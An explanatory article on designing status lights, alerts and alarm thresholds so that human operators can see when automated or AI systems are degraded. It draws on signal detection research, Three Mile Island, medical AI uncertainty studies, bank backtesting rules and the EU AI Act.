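# Designing status displays that tell human operators when an AI or automated system is unsafe or degraded

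## What a status display does and how its signals can fail

A status display shows the condition of an automated system to its operator, the person who supervises it. The most common form is a coloured light that is green while the system works normally and amber or red when it does not. Control rooms, cockpits, cars and hospitals have used status displays for decades, and people now use similar ones to supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. The operator can correct, stop or replace the system, but to do so in time, they must know about both outright failures and degraded states, in which the system still runs but is less reliable than usual.

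### The operator's position

When automation does the work, the operator mostly watches, and people are bad at watching. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial process control, cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source of information where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch instead, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm itself failed. It may well be that nobody would, because operators stop checking equipment that has run well for a long time. Bainbridge also argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing until the leak is too big to correct.

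Most operators also have other work. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe alarm systems in aviation and the process industries as a way to free people from constant monitoring so they can focus on other tasks until there is an alert. This makes the display especially important, because an operator who is busy with another task may have no other cue that something is wrong.

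AI agents put their users in much the same position. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that a person cannot steer an agent command by command while it runs for hours or days, and so has to supervise, dividing limited attention among several agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build agents to present their own processing on their own terms, and that a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop". A green light that only repeats an agent's own report of success would not let them do that.

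### Status lights, alerts and requests for approval

A status light is always on, and the operator looks at it when convenient. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how AI agents report their state, includes a sample dashboard with a strip of twelve coloured segments, one per agent, above a table that lists the agents most in need of attention first. Each row shows the time since the agent's last "heartbeat", a routine signal that it is still running. When an agent becomes unreachable, the dashboard marks its last known task as stale. This partly answers Bainbridge's question, since a light that stays green only because nothing has updated it looks the same as one that is green because the agent is working.

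An alert is an event that begins at a particular moment, often with a sound, and is meant to draw the operator's attention away from something else. In *ATC Signaling Systems*, a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) use "alarm" for a danger already present and "alert" for one expected soon, but they note that researchers have often used the words interchangeably. In the broad sense, an alert is any signal meant to draw attention to a possible problem.

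When a system requests approval, it stops and waits for an answer. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for running several AI coding agents at once, shows these requests on the same screen as its status lights. A working agent's card has a blue "running" label. In the paper's example, one agent has no fault but needs the developer to decide how its program should exit after skipping some records, and its card returns to blue once the developer decides. Another card turns green for "completed" and shows a prompt to inspect the result, so green means that the work is finished and needs checking, not that all is well.

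Requests, alerts and status lights differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Work is held up if a request goes unanswered, and a problem can grow if an alert does. A status light has no effect if nobody looks at it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most alerts come from a monitor, a sensor or program that measures some quantity and signals when the value crosses a threshold. The standard way to describe a monitor's performance is signal detection theory, which defines four outcomes. A hit is an alert during a real problem, a false alarm is an alert when there is no problem, a miss is a problem that triggers no alert, and a correct rejection is the absence of an alert when all is normal.

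A hypothetical monitor runs on a system for 1,000 hours. A fault is present in 10 of those hours, a base rate of 1%. The monitor detects the fault in 9 of those 10 hours and gives false alarms in 10% of the 990 normal hours.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 hits | 99 false alarms | 108 |
| No alert | 1 miss | 891 correct rejections | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

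The operator sees 108 alerts, and 9 of them are real. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that indicate a real problem, here 9/108, or about 8%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "all normal" indications that are correct, here 891/892, or 99.9%. The high NPV doesn't show that the monitor works, because 990 of the 1,000 hours are normal and a broken monitor that never gave an alert would still have an NPV of 99%.

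Is this a bad monitor? The usual measure of how well a monitor separates faults from normal running is its sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the monitor does no better than chance. With $H = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, d′ is a respectable 2.56. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formula to people who check AI-assisted work, counting corrected errors as hits and wrongly changed true statements as false alarms.

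Compare a monitor from a real experiment. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a traffic display that alerted them to 36 of 46 aircraft on a conflicting course and, wrongly, to 10 of 34 harmless ones. Its d′ was only 1.33, yet its PPV was 78%. The base rate accounts for the difference. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, far more than in any actual airspace, as Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge. With $b$ for the base rate, the relation is:

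$$\text{PPV} = \frac{H\,b}{H\,b + F\,(1-b)}$$

When the base rate $b$ is tiny, false alarms from normal hours far outnumber correct alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observe that this happens even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, make the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most alarms from even a good sensor will be false.

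A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose the designer of the invented monitor cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% without improving the sensor, so that d′ stays at 2.56. On the standard normal-curve model, false alarms drop from 99 to about 10 and the PPV rises to nearly 40%, but the monitor catches only about 6 of the 10 faults instead of 9. Keeping all 9 hits while making half the alerts true would require a better sensor, with a d′ of about 3.6.

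### Compliance and reliance

An operator can respond to a monitor in two ways. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance means refraining from action while the system shows that all is normal. With a fire alarm, compliance is leaving the building when it sounds, and reliance is staying at your desk because it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer suggested this distinction in 2001, after an experiment with a simulated production task. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reports that students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding throughout to warnings that carried no information. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

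A perfectly rational operator's compliance would depend only on the PPV, and their reliance only on the NPV. False alarms should then reduce compliance, with people responding late or not at all, which is the cry-wolf effect. Misses should reduce reliance. An operator who has learned not to trust silence goes back to checking the raw readings, and their other work suffers.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report whose journal version followed in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a deliberately awkward gauge for failures, which occurred on half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect voice alert. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed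 32 of the 40 failures.

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, presumably because they checked the gauge first. These response times fit Meyer's scheme, but false alarms also damaged reliance, which does not fit. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed anything, so its users had no reason to check the gauge until they heard an alert. They checked it anyway, and their tracking error in the quiet periods averaged 243, against roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The group with the miss-prone aid averaged 182, but with only eight students per group, the difference between 182 and 243 could have been chance.

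False alarms may lower trust in the whole device because they are conspicuous and annoying, while misses can pass unnoticed. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) removed most of that difference by telling participants after every answer whether they had been right. Their 60 students searched blurred images for a target digit. In two of the four blocks, a red or green cue came before each image; the other two had no cues and provided a baseline. The accuracy of green cues had no detectable effect on how far students followed red ones, but the accuracy of red cues strongly affected how far they relied on green ones. When green was right 90% of the time, students relied on it if red was right 95% of the time, but gave it no weight if red was right only 75% of the time. The greater visibility of false alarms, at least as a simple explanation,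 cannot account for this. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that people fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, and stop relying on green cues at any sign of trouble.

The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports that the spillover appeared in the students' decisions and response times but not in their subjective estimates. Asking operators whether they trust the green light may therefore be a poor way to measure their trust.

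However, three later studies that Ruskin and colleagues review found spillover in both directions, with misses also lowering compliance somewhat. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cautions that the greater harm from false alarms comes mostly from difficult detection tasks, and cites a study in which easily seen misses and false alarms hurt trust about equally. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert threshold for a second group of pilots, so that false alarms outnumbered misses four to one, flight-tracking error fell and the pilots detected conflicts better, though some of their responses were slower. About 70% of the alerts in that condition were still true, and they warn against extending the result to systems where the figure is well below half.

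That warning applies to nearly all of this evidence. In these experiments a problem was present about half the time and the PPV never fell much below 56%, so no participant faced an alert with a PPV as low as 8%. A popular rule of thumb has the same weakness. Onnasch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did worse with an aid than without one once its reliability fell below roughly 70%. The invented monitor is right in 900 of its 1,000 hours, so it would pass with 90% reliability, even though it raises eleven false alarms for every fault it catches.

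The best-supported conclusion is that false alarms slow operators' response to alerts. They probably also make operators rely less on the green light, since two quite different experiments found this. A designer therefore cannot treat a false red as a harmless precaution.

### From signal to action

A correct signal can prevent harm only if the operator notices it, understands it, decides what to do and acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, describes a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and lists the conditions it needs to work.

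Whether operators notice a problem depends first on the relevant information reaching the display early enough. It then depends on the signal's position, contrast and sound, and on how many other signals compete for their attention. In the first of Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, pilots told conflicts from harmless traffic much better when a voice gave the alert than when the display's border turned red (d′ of 2.14 against 1.37).

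To understand the signal, the operator has to know what a colour or level stands for and how likely a real problem is. Text labels help. Staged alarms, which have more than two levels, also help if the operator can use the differences between levels. Gaube and colleagues also recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem and feedback on how past cases turned out.

They recommend guidelines to help operators decide whether and when to intervene. A radiologist who sees that an AI tool has misread a scan needs to know whether to override that one result, report a pattern, or do both. Operators who believe that stopping the system is expensive and that most alerts are false will often think it sensible to wait.

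To act, an operator needs authority, skill and a control that works in the time available. The radiologist can correct a report, but the decision to suspend the tool for a whole group of patients may belong to the clinical lead, so the display has to reach that person too. Skill is harder to supply through a display. Bainbridge noted that manual skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again by the time the process behaves abnormally and they have to take over.

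## Deciding which states to show and how to measure them

An operator can act on a status light only if it has a definite meaning, so a designer should first write down the question the light is meant to answer. What the operator should do differently now, if anything, is a more useful question than "Is the system all right?", which is too vague because the answer can be no for several reasons, each calling for a different response. The designer then has to find a quantity that answers the chosen question, which is usually harder.

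### What an amber light can mean

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that reads screening mammograms (breast X-rays) and puts a coloured light next to each one. Amber could mean that the image shows signs of cancer, which is a hazard in the world that the tool has correctly detected. It could also mean that the tool has low confidence in its output for that one image. Or it could mean that the tool has made more mistakes than usual since the hospital bought new scanners, in which case its general performance has fallen and the images with a green light are suspect too.

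Suppose a screening tool uses the same amber light for probable cancer, doubt about an image, and a general fall in the tool's performance. The radiologist should recall the woman for more tests if the light means probable cancer, read the image without the tool's help if it means doubt, and stop relying on the tool if its performance has fallen. Because the light doesn't distinguish these states, radiologists will sometimes choose the wrong response. A radiologist who mistakes doubt for probable cancer recalls healthy women. One who mistakes a general decline for doubt about a single image reads that image carefully but keeps trusting the tool when the light is green.

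Radiologists also come to trust a shared light less. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 amber images and finds that 19 are normal. If amber means the tool is unsure, and the tool does make more mistakes on images like these, the light was useful all 20 times, but if amber means the tool suspects cancer, 19 of the lights were false alarms and the positive predictive value was only 5%. A radiologist who can't tell which meaning applies will see most of the lights as false alarms and respond more slowly to the next one.

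Conditions that call for the same action can share a light, and conditions that call for different actions need different ones. Here is how that might look in the invented hospital:

| State | Trigger | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low probability of cancer, low uncertainty, all checks up to date | Accepts the result |
| Suspected cancer | High probability of cancer, low uncertainty | Recalls the woman for more tests |
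| Unsure of this image | High uncertainty, or an image unlike the training data | Reads the image without the tool |
| Inputs changed | This month's images differ from the reference set | Orders extra checks on a sample |
| Degraded | Errors on checked images reach a set limit | Stops using the tool |
| Monitor not working | No fresh result from one of the checks | Calls technical support |
| Stopped | The tool returns no results | Reads all images in the usual way |

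"Suspected cancer" and "unsure" describe one image and belong beside it. The last four states describe the tool and its monitor, and need their own place on the screen. This is because an image can have a green light while the tool is degraded, and the green light then means very little. The hospital also has to decide in advance whether the tool may keep working while technical support repairs a monitor.

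### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

Even a light with a clear meaning can mislead if the designer connects it to the wrong signal. The standard example is a light in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a pressure-relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened as it should have but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that October that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications, and the leak lasted for more than two hours.

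During that time the operators also cut the emergency cooling, which had come on automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, because they feared the system was filling with water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that full emergency cooling would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open, so the lamp was one of several causes, along with poor training and inadequate procedures.

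The lamp was added because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. It probably looked like a good fix, since a working valve closes when it gets the signal. But the lamp could be wrong only when the valve failed, which was the situation it was added to reveal. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the accident's root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

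The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. If an agent's card changes to "stopped" as soon as the user presses the stop button, it shows only that the command was sent, and a program the agent started earlier may still be running. The card should change to "stopped" only when a separate check finds that nothing is running. Without that check, the card should use a label such as "stop signal sent", so the user knows there is something left to check.

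### When the monitor is not working

A broken monitor often makes a system look healthy. During the Three Mile Island accident, several instruments went off-scale, and the alarm printer ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Software can fail in the same way. A frozen screen can still show the last green light, and an error counter can read zero because nobody has checked any cases.

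The display must never show green for "monitor not working". The simplest way to ensure this is to show green only while every check has a current reading within limits. Each reading expires after a set time, so if one is missing or too old, the light stops being green even if nothing has detected a fault. The display should also start in "monitor not working" and stay there until the first readings arrive.

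A failed monitor needs its own indication, separate from amber and red. When a monitor fails, the system may be fine or in serious trouble, and the operator needs to know that its condition is unknown. The repair is also different, because the fault is in a sensor or a data feed. If sensors break more often than the system does, a shared red light will mostly mean a broken sensor, and operators will soon learn this.

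Expiry times catch a monitor that has stopped sending readings, but not one that sends fresh but wrong readings, so someone should occasionally feed the monitor a known fault and check whether the light changes. Even a working monitor will miss faults it was not built to detect, such as car failures that trigger no warning to the driver.

### Confidence, and why it is not enough

A status display can use an AI model's confidence in each output, provided the model is calibrated. Many models produce a probability, such as a 90% chance that an image is normal, and the display could show green when that probability is above a set level. In a calibrated model, about 90% of the outputs given with 90% confidence are correct. Developers can test calibration by grouping past outputs by confidence and checking what share of each group was correct. Modern neural networks often fail this test because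 they are overconfident.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can make confident errors, which are the most dangerous kind because the operator has no reason to check them. If a model gives 1,000 outputs with 99% confidence and 990 are right, its calibration is perfect, but the display shows the same green light for the ten errors as for the correct answers.

Some measures of uncertainty go further than the model's stated probability. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, reviews the main ones for medical AI. The cheapest is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, it is:

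$$E(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is at its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.08 when $p$ is 0.99. It is low whenever $p$ is close to 0 or 1, even if the prediction is wrong.

Another approach is to train several models and check whether they give different answers. Fan notes that such ensembles are often more reliable than a single model, but take a lot of computation to train and are slow to run. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one model several times with random parts switched off, which avoids the extra training but still takes more time for every answer. Bayesian neural networks give each of the model's parameters a range of possible values, and often need training from scratch. Running time may be the deciding factor for a status light that has to keep up with a live system. Even an ensemble can miss a confident error, because models trained on the same data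 can give the same wrong answer.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

The best test of a separate uncertainty measure comes from Dutch breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every exam. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues applied an AI model to 41,469 past exams from 15,522 women (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). For each exam, the model gave a probability of cancer and an estimate of that probability's uncertainty. Verboom's team settled on the entropy of the mean score for the most suspicious region in the image as the uncertainty estimate.

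If the uncertainty was low, the model's probability alone determined the result. The woman was cleared if it was below a threshold and recalled if it was above. If the uncertainty was high, the two radiologists' readings determined the result, whatever the probability. The researchers set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested the strategy on the other half.

The model could decide 38% of exams alone. The strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for ordinary double reading. The uncertainty measure separated easier exams from harder ones. The model's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of cancers from healthy exams, was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest. Cancer was about as common among the certain exams (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6), so the certain exams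 were not simply the healthy ones.

For example, the model gave two of the cancers scores of 40 and 44, too low for a recall based on the probability alone. But their uncertainty values were high, at 0.86 and 0.98, so the strategy sent both exams to radiologists, who had recalled the women.

The model would have missed one cancer that the original screening had found. It gave a 52-year-old woman's exam a score of 30 with an uncertainty of only 0.57, which counted as certain. The cancer was an early form, ductal carcinoma in situ. One radiologist had seen nothing, the other was suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall. A single confident miss is reassuring, but the test exams came from the same screening programme as those used to set the thresholds, so the study could not show whether the uncertainty measure would be reliable on unfamiliar scanners or patients.

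No radiologist in the study saw an "unsure" label, because the exams and their readings were from 2003 to 2018. People might read an exam differently if they knew that the AI was uncertain about it. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a medical news outlet, that the numbers will probably differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam. Under this strategy, RSNA reports, the AI alone would have decided 19% of recalls, although most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The researchers suggest a more cautious version in which the AI decides alone only when it is certain and the probability of cancer is low.

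### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

A model can also be wrong because an input is unlike anything in its training data. One way to catch this is to measure how far each new case lies from the nearest training cases. Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, tried it on a small model that classifies tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, as high-risk or low-risk. The model had only 100 training cases and used two features from a CT scan, the tumour's roundness and a measure of its brightness. For each new patient they calculated an uncertainty score for each class. For the high-risk class, the formula comes to:

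$$U_{\text{high}} = \frac{D_{\text{high}}^2}{D_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{high}}$ is the distance to the nearest high-risk training case and $D_{\text{low}}$ is the distance to the nearest low-risk one. A score near zero means the patient looks like the known high-risk cases and unlike the low-risk ones.

For one patient, the model gave a 98% probability of a high-risk tumour, but the tumour was low-risk. The score was 0.07, low enough to indicate a safe prediction. The case was 0.51 from the nearest high-risk case, farther than three quarters of the distances within that group, and 3.83 from the nearest low-risk case. Because the score divides by the distance to the nearest low-risk case, it was low even though the patient did not closely resemble the cases in either group.

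The plain distance would have done better here. For another patient, van Daalen and colleagues used a traffic light based on that distance. It showed low uncertainty for distances below the median in the training data, medium up to the 75th percentile and high above that. It would have put the 98% patient in the highest category. But it would have shown green for a third patient, whose high-risk tumour was wrongly predicted to be "low-risk", because the tumour lay 0.19 from the nearest low-risk case, just below the median of 0.20. The tumour looked like an ordinary low-risk one in both features, so no measure of distance based on those features could have revealed the mistake.

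These are single patients from a teaching example, so they show how such measures can fail but not how often. Van Daalen and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for this kind of traffic light separately for each model and clinic, rather than using generic ones.

Drift is a change in the inputs as a whole. A monitor can compare this month's images with a reference set by average brightness, patients' ages or the share of missing data. Each image may look normal even though the collection has shifted, for example because a new scanner produces slightly brighter pictures. The monitor doesn't need correct answers to measure drift, so it can detect a shift long before anyone has counted errors.

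Measuring input drift does not show whether the change matters. The model may handle brighter pictures well, in which case a red light would be a false alarm. The measure can also miss a serious decline, because the right answer may change while the inputs stay the same. If criminals learned to imitate ordinary customers, for example, a fraud detector would receive the same kinds of payment as before. The sample table therefore calls for extra checks when inputs drift and reserves "degraded" for a rise in errors.

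### Counting errors on checked cases

To find out how often a system is wrong, someone has to compare its outputs with the truth. Of the four measures, only counting errors can directly expose confident errors, and only if reviewers also check confident outputs. If radiologists review only the exams marked "unsure", the count leaves out any errors in the rest. Routine checks therefore have to include a random sample of green cases, even though most of these will contain no errors.

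Checking a system's accuracy is slow, and the samples are small. For example, some cancers that a screening misses are found only months later. A system that is wrong in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of showing no errors in 20 random checks, so 20 correct cases are weak evidence for showing a green light.

Since the 1990s, banking regulators have used a rule for turning an error count into a colour. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (1996), which sets international standards for bank regulation, published it in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading in a day, and the estimate is meant to cover the losses on 99% of days. Supervisors count the days with bigger losses, called exceptions, over 250 trading days, about a year.

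A sound model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but chance will produce more in some years. *Backtesting exception KPI*, a guide to the rule, explains that yellow begins at the lowest number of exceptions for which a sound model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. Red begins where this probability reaches 99.99%. Over 250 days, 0 to 4 exceptions are therefore green, 5 to 9 are yellow, and 10 or more are red.

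If the exceptions are independent of each other, the probability that a sound model leaves green is:

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{250-k} \approx 0.108$$

So about one sound model in nine will be yellow or red after a year. Only about one in 4,000 will be red, so red is strong evidence against a model. Green is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. By the same calculation, a model that covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as it should, has a 44% chance of staying green. At 97% coverage, the chance is still 13%.

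The rule gives yellow a definite meaning. The version from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, calls the middle zone amber and describes it as covering results that could come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. It encourages the bank to present more information about the model before acting. Amber is therefore an instruction to investigate, and red means the model is almost certainly wrong.

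An AI tool with an accepted error rate of 1% could use the same limits on 250 randomly checked cases. For a different rate or sample size, the designer would need to recalculate the limits. Errors also tend to cluster, because one faulty scanner can spoil a week of images, and a sound tool then leaves green more often than the formula predicts. If the count is updated daily over the latest 250 cases, even a sound tool will probably turn yellow at some point over several years, because it has so many chances to cross the limit. The thresholds therefore affect how much attention operators will give to yellow.

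The rule still applies, in revised form. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the backtesting chapter of its current standards, adds a second test, which measures how well a model explains actual profits and losses. This version took effect on 1 January 2023, but the standards bind banks only through national rules, so the dates and details differ between countries. Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, for example, has the same three colours and 250-day count, and uses the colour to set a scaling factor on the bank's measured market risk.

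### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it well enough to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop the system in a safe state.

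Under Article 13, the provider's instructions to the organisation using the system must give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. A designer of a status display could take several triggers from this list. If the instructions list lower accuracy on images from older scanners, for instance, the display can mark every such image as "unsure".

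Neither article mentions lights, levels or thresholds. *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, lists dashboard warnings as one way to meet the monitoring requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Even with excellent instructions from the provider, a hospital could put the tool's light where nobody looks at it.

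These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Machinery is regulated separately, with equivalent requirements due by 2 August 2028.

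Providers also lack most of the technical standards they need to work out how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers quality management, and the others were still in development.

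## Choosing the number of levels and where to set the thresholds

The AI Act leaves the number of levels and the position of the thresholds to the designer. Adding levels to a plain green and red display gives the operator more information. In experiments, this has often kept people from acting on false alarms but has rarely helped them catch more faults. In the most direct comparison, a plain red light with a stricter threshold did better than extra levels at both, although this may not work for rare faults.

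### One scale, several thresholds

Faults tend to raise the value a monitor measures, such as a temperature or an AI model's estimate of risk, but the value also varies in normal operation, so some normal cases score higher than some faulty ones. Signal detection theory models this as two overlapping bell curves on the same scale, one for normal cases, centred on 0, and one for faults, centred further to the right. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, the distance between their centres is d′.

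A binary alarm has one threshold on this scale and shows red for every case above it. A staged alarm adds a second, higher threshold, so a case is green below the first threshold, yellow between the two and red above the second. A third threshold adds amber between yellow and red. Cases higher on the scale are more likely to be faults, so each colour has its own PPV. The extra thresholds don't change the monitor's d′, but they show operators whether a case barely crossed the first threshold or went far beyond it, which a binary alarm doesn't show.

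The idea comes from Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their participants did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colours in one version and synthetic speech in another. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. However, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) notes that the study had only four participants.

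Wiczorek and Manzey also distinguish likelihood alarms from alerts graded by urgency. A collision warning in a car, for example, may turn from yellow to red as the gap closes, so yellow means there is still time. In a likelihood alarm, yellow means the evidence is weak, and the alarm may never turn red. A driver should brake gently for a yellow urgency warning but look up for a yellow likelihood alarm, so a designer who wants to show both urgency and likelihood shouldn't use the same yellow for both.

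### A worked example

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin tested staged alarms in a simulated chemical plant. In the version used in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), an automatic monitor with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.7 checks 100 containers, 30 of which are faulty. The first threshold is low, slightly below the mean of the distribution for good containers, so the monitor flags 29 of the 30 faulty containers but also 39 good ones. As a binary alarm, it has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 29/68, or 43%.

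A second threshold, about 1.85 to the right of the normal centre, picks out the 16 strongest alerts. Fourteen of these are real, so the PPV of red is 88%. The other 52 alerts are yellow, with a PPV of 29%. In the four-level version, another threshold at about 1.0 splits these 52 into 18 amber and 34 yellow. The table gives the counts that follow from the published PPVs. Its last column gives the share of real faults if the same monitor were used where only 1% of cases were faulty.

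| Colour | Cases per 100 | Real faults | Normal cases | Share that are faults | Share at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% | 14% |
| Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Green | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% | 0.08% |

An operator who acted only on red here would rarely respond to a false alarm, but would miss 16 of the 30 faulty containers. Those 16 never turn red because the red threshold lies to the right of the centre of the fault curve.

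### The same alarm when faults are rare

Thirty faults in 100 cases is far more than most real systems have. With a 1% base rate and the same thresholds, the red light still comes on for 14 of every 30 faults ($H = 0.467$) and for 2 of every 70 normal cases ($F = 0.0286$). But there are now 99 normal cases for each fault:

$$\text{PPV}_{\text{red}} = \frac{0.467 \times 0.01}{0.467 \times 0.01 + 0.0286 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$$

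In 1,000 cases, red would come on about 33 times, 5 times for a fault and 28 times for a normal case. Operators who had learned to trust red in the experiment would be wrong six times out of seven when it came on. Yellow and amber together would come on another 528 times and catch 5 more faults. To restore the 88% while catching the same share of faults, the monitor would need a d′ of about 3.1.

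Is a 14% alert worth answering? That depends on the costs. If a missed fault costs $k$ times as much as an unnecessary response, answering pays whenever:

$$\text{PPV} > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

For a PPV of 14%, $k$ has to be more than about 6. If the fault could wreck a machine, the operator should make a two-minute check every time, but the same red light may not justify shutting down a factory. The designer therefore needs to know how the operator will respond to an alert before deciding whether its PPV is good enough.

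Some real AI monitors perform much like the Berlin one. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* (2025) describes a model that estimates, each day, the risk that a patient will die in intensive care within 48 hours. With the alarm threshold set at a predicted risk of 2.1%, it detected 85.7% of the patient days that preceded a death and gave an alarm on 29% of all patient days. With the threshold at 20%, it detected 43.7% and gave an alarm on 4.5%. In a ten-bed unit, the lower threshold would produce about three alarms a day and the higher one about one every two days.

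These figures imply a d′ of 1.7 to 1.8 and a base rate of about 4.5%. The positive predictive value is then about 13% at the loose threshold and 44% at the strict one. If a hospital used both thresholds to make a three-level light, red would be right about 44% of the time and yellow about 8%. Roughly 1% of green days would still precede a death. Doctors might reasonably reassess every red patient, but it is unclear what they should do about yellow, which would appear on a quarter of all patient days.

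### What people do with the extra levels

Participants in the Berlin experiments did two jobs at once on the same screen. In one, they ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the answer within 15 seconds. In the other, a light showed the monitor's assessment of each passing container, and they could click "repair" or leave the container alone. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each wrong decision about a container, whether they had missed a fault or repaired a good container.

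Wiczorek and Manzey tested 60 people with either a binary or a three-level alarm. Among participants who had to rely on the alarm light alone, users of the binary alarm responded to about 70% of alerts, while users of the three-level alarm responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones. Users of the three-level alarm also made fewer wrong decisions about containers, completed more orders and trusted the alarm more than users of the binary alarm. Among participants who could inspect a container before deciding, users of the three-level alarm still completed more orders but no longer made better decisions.

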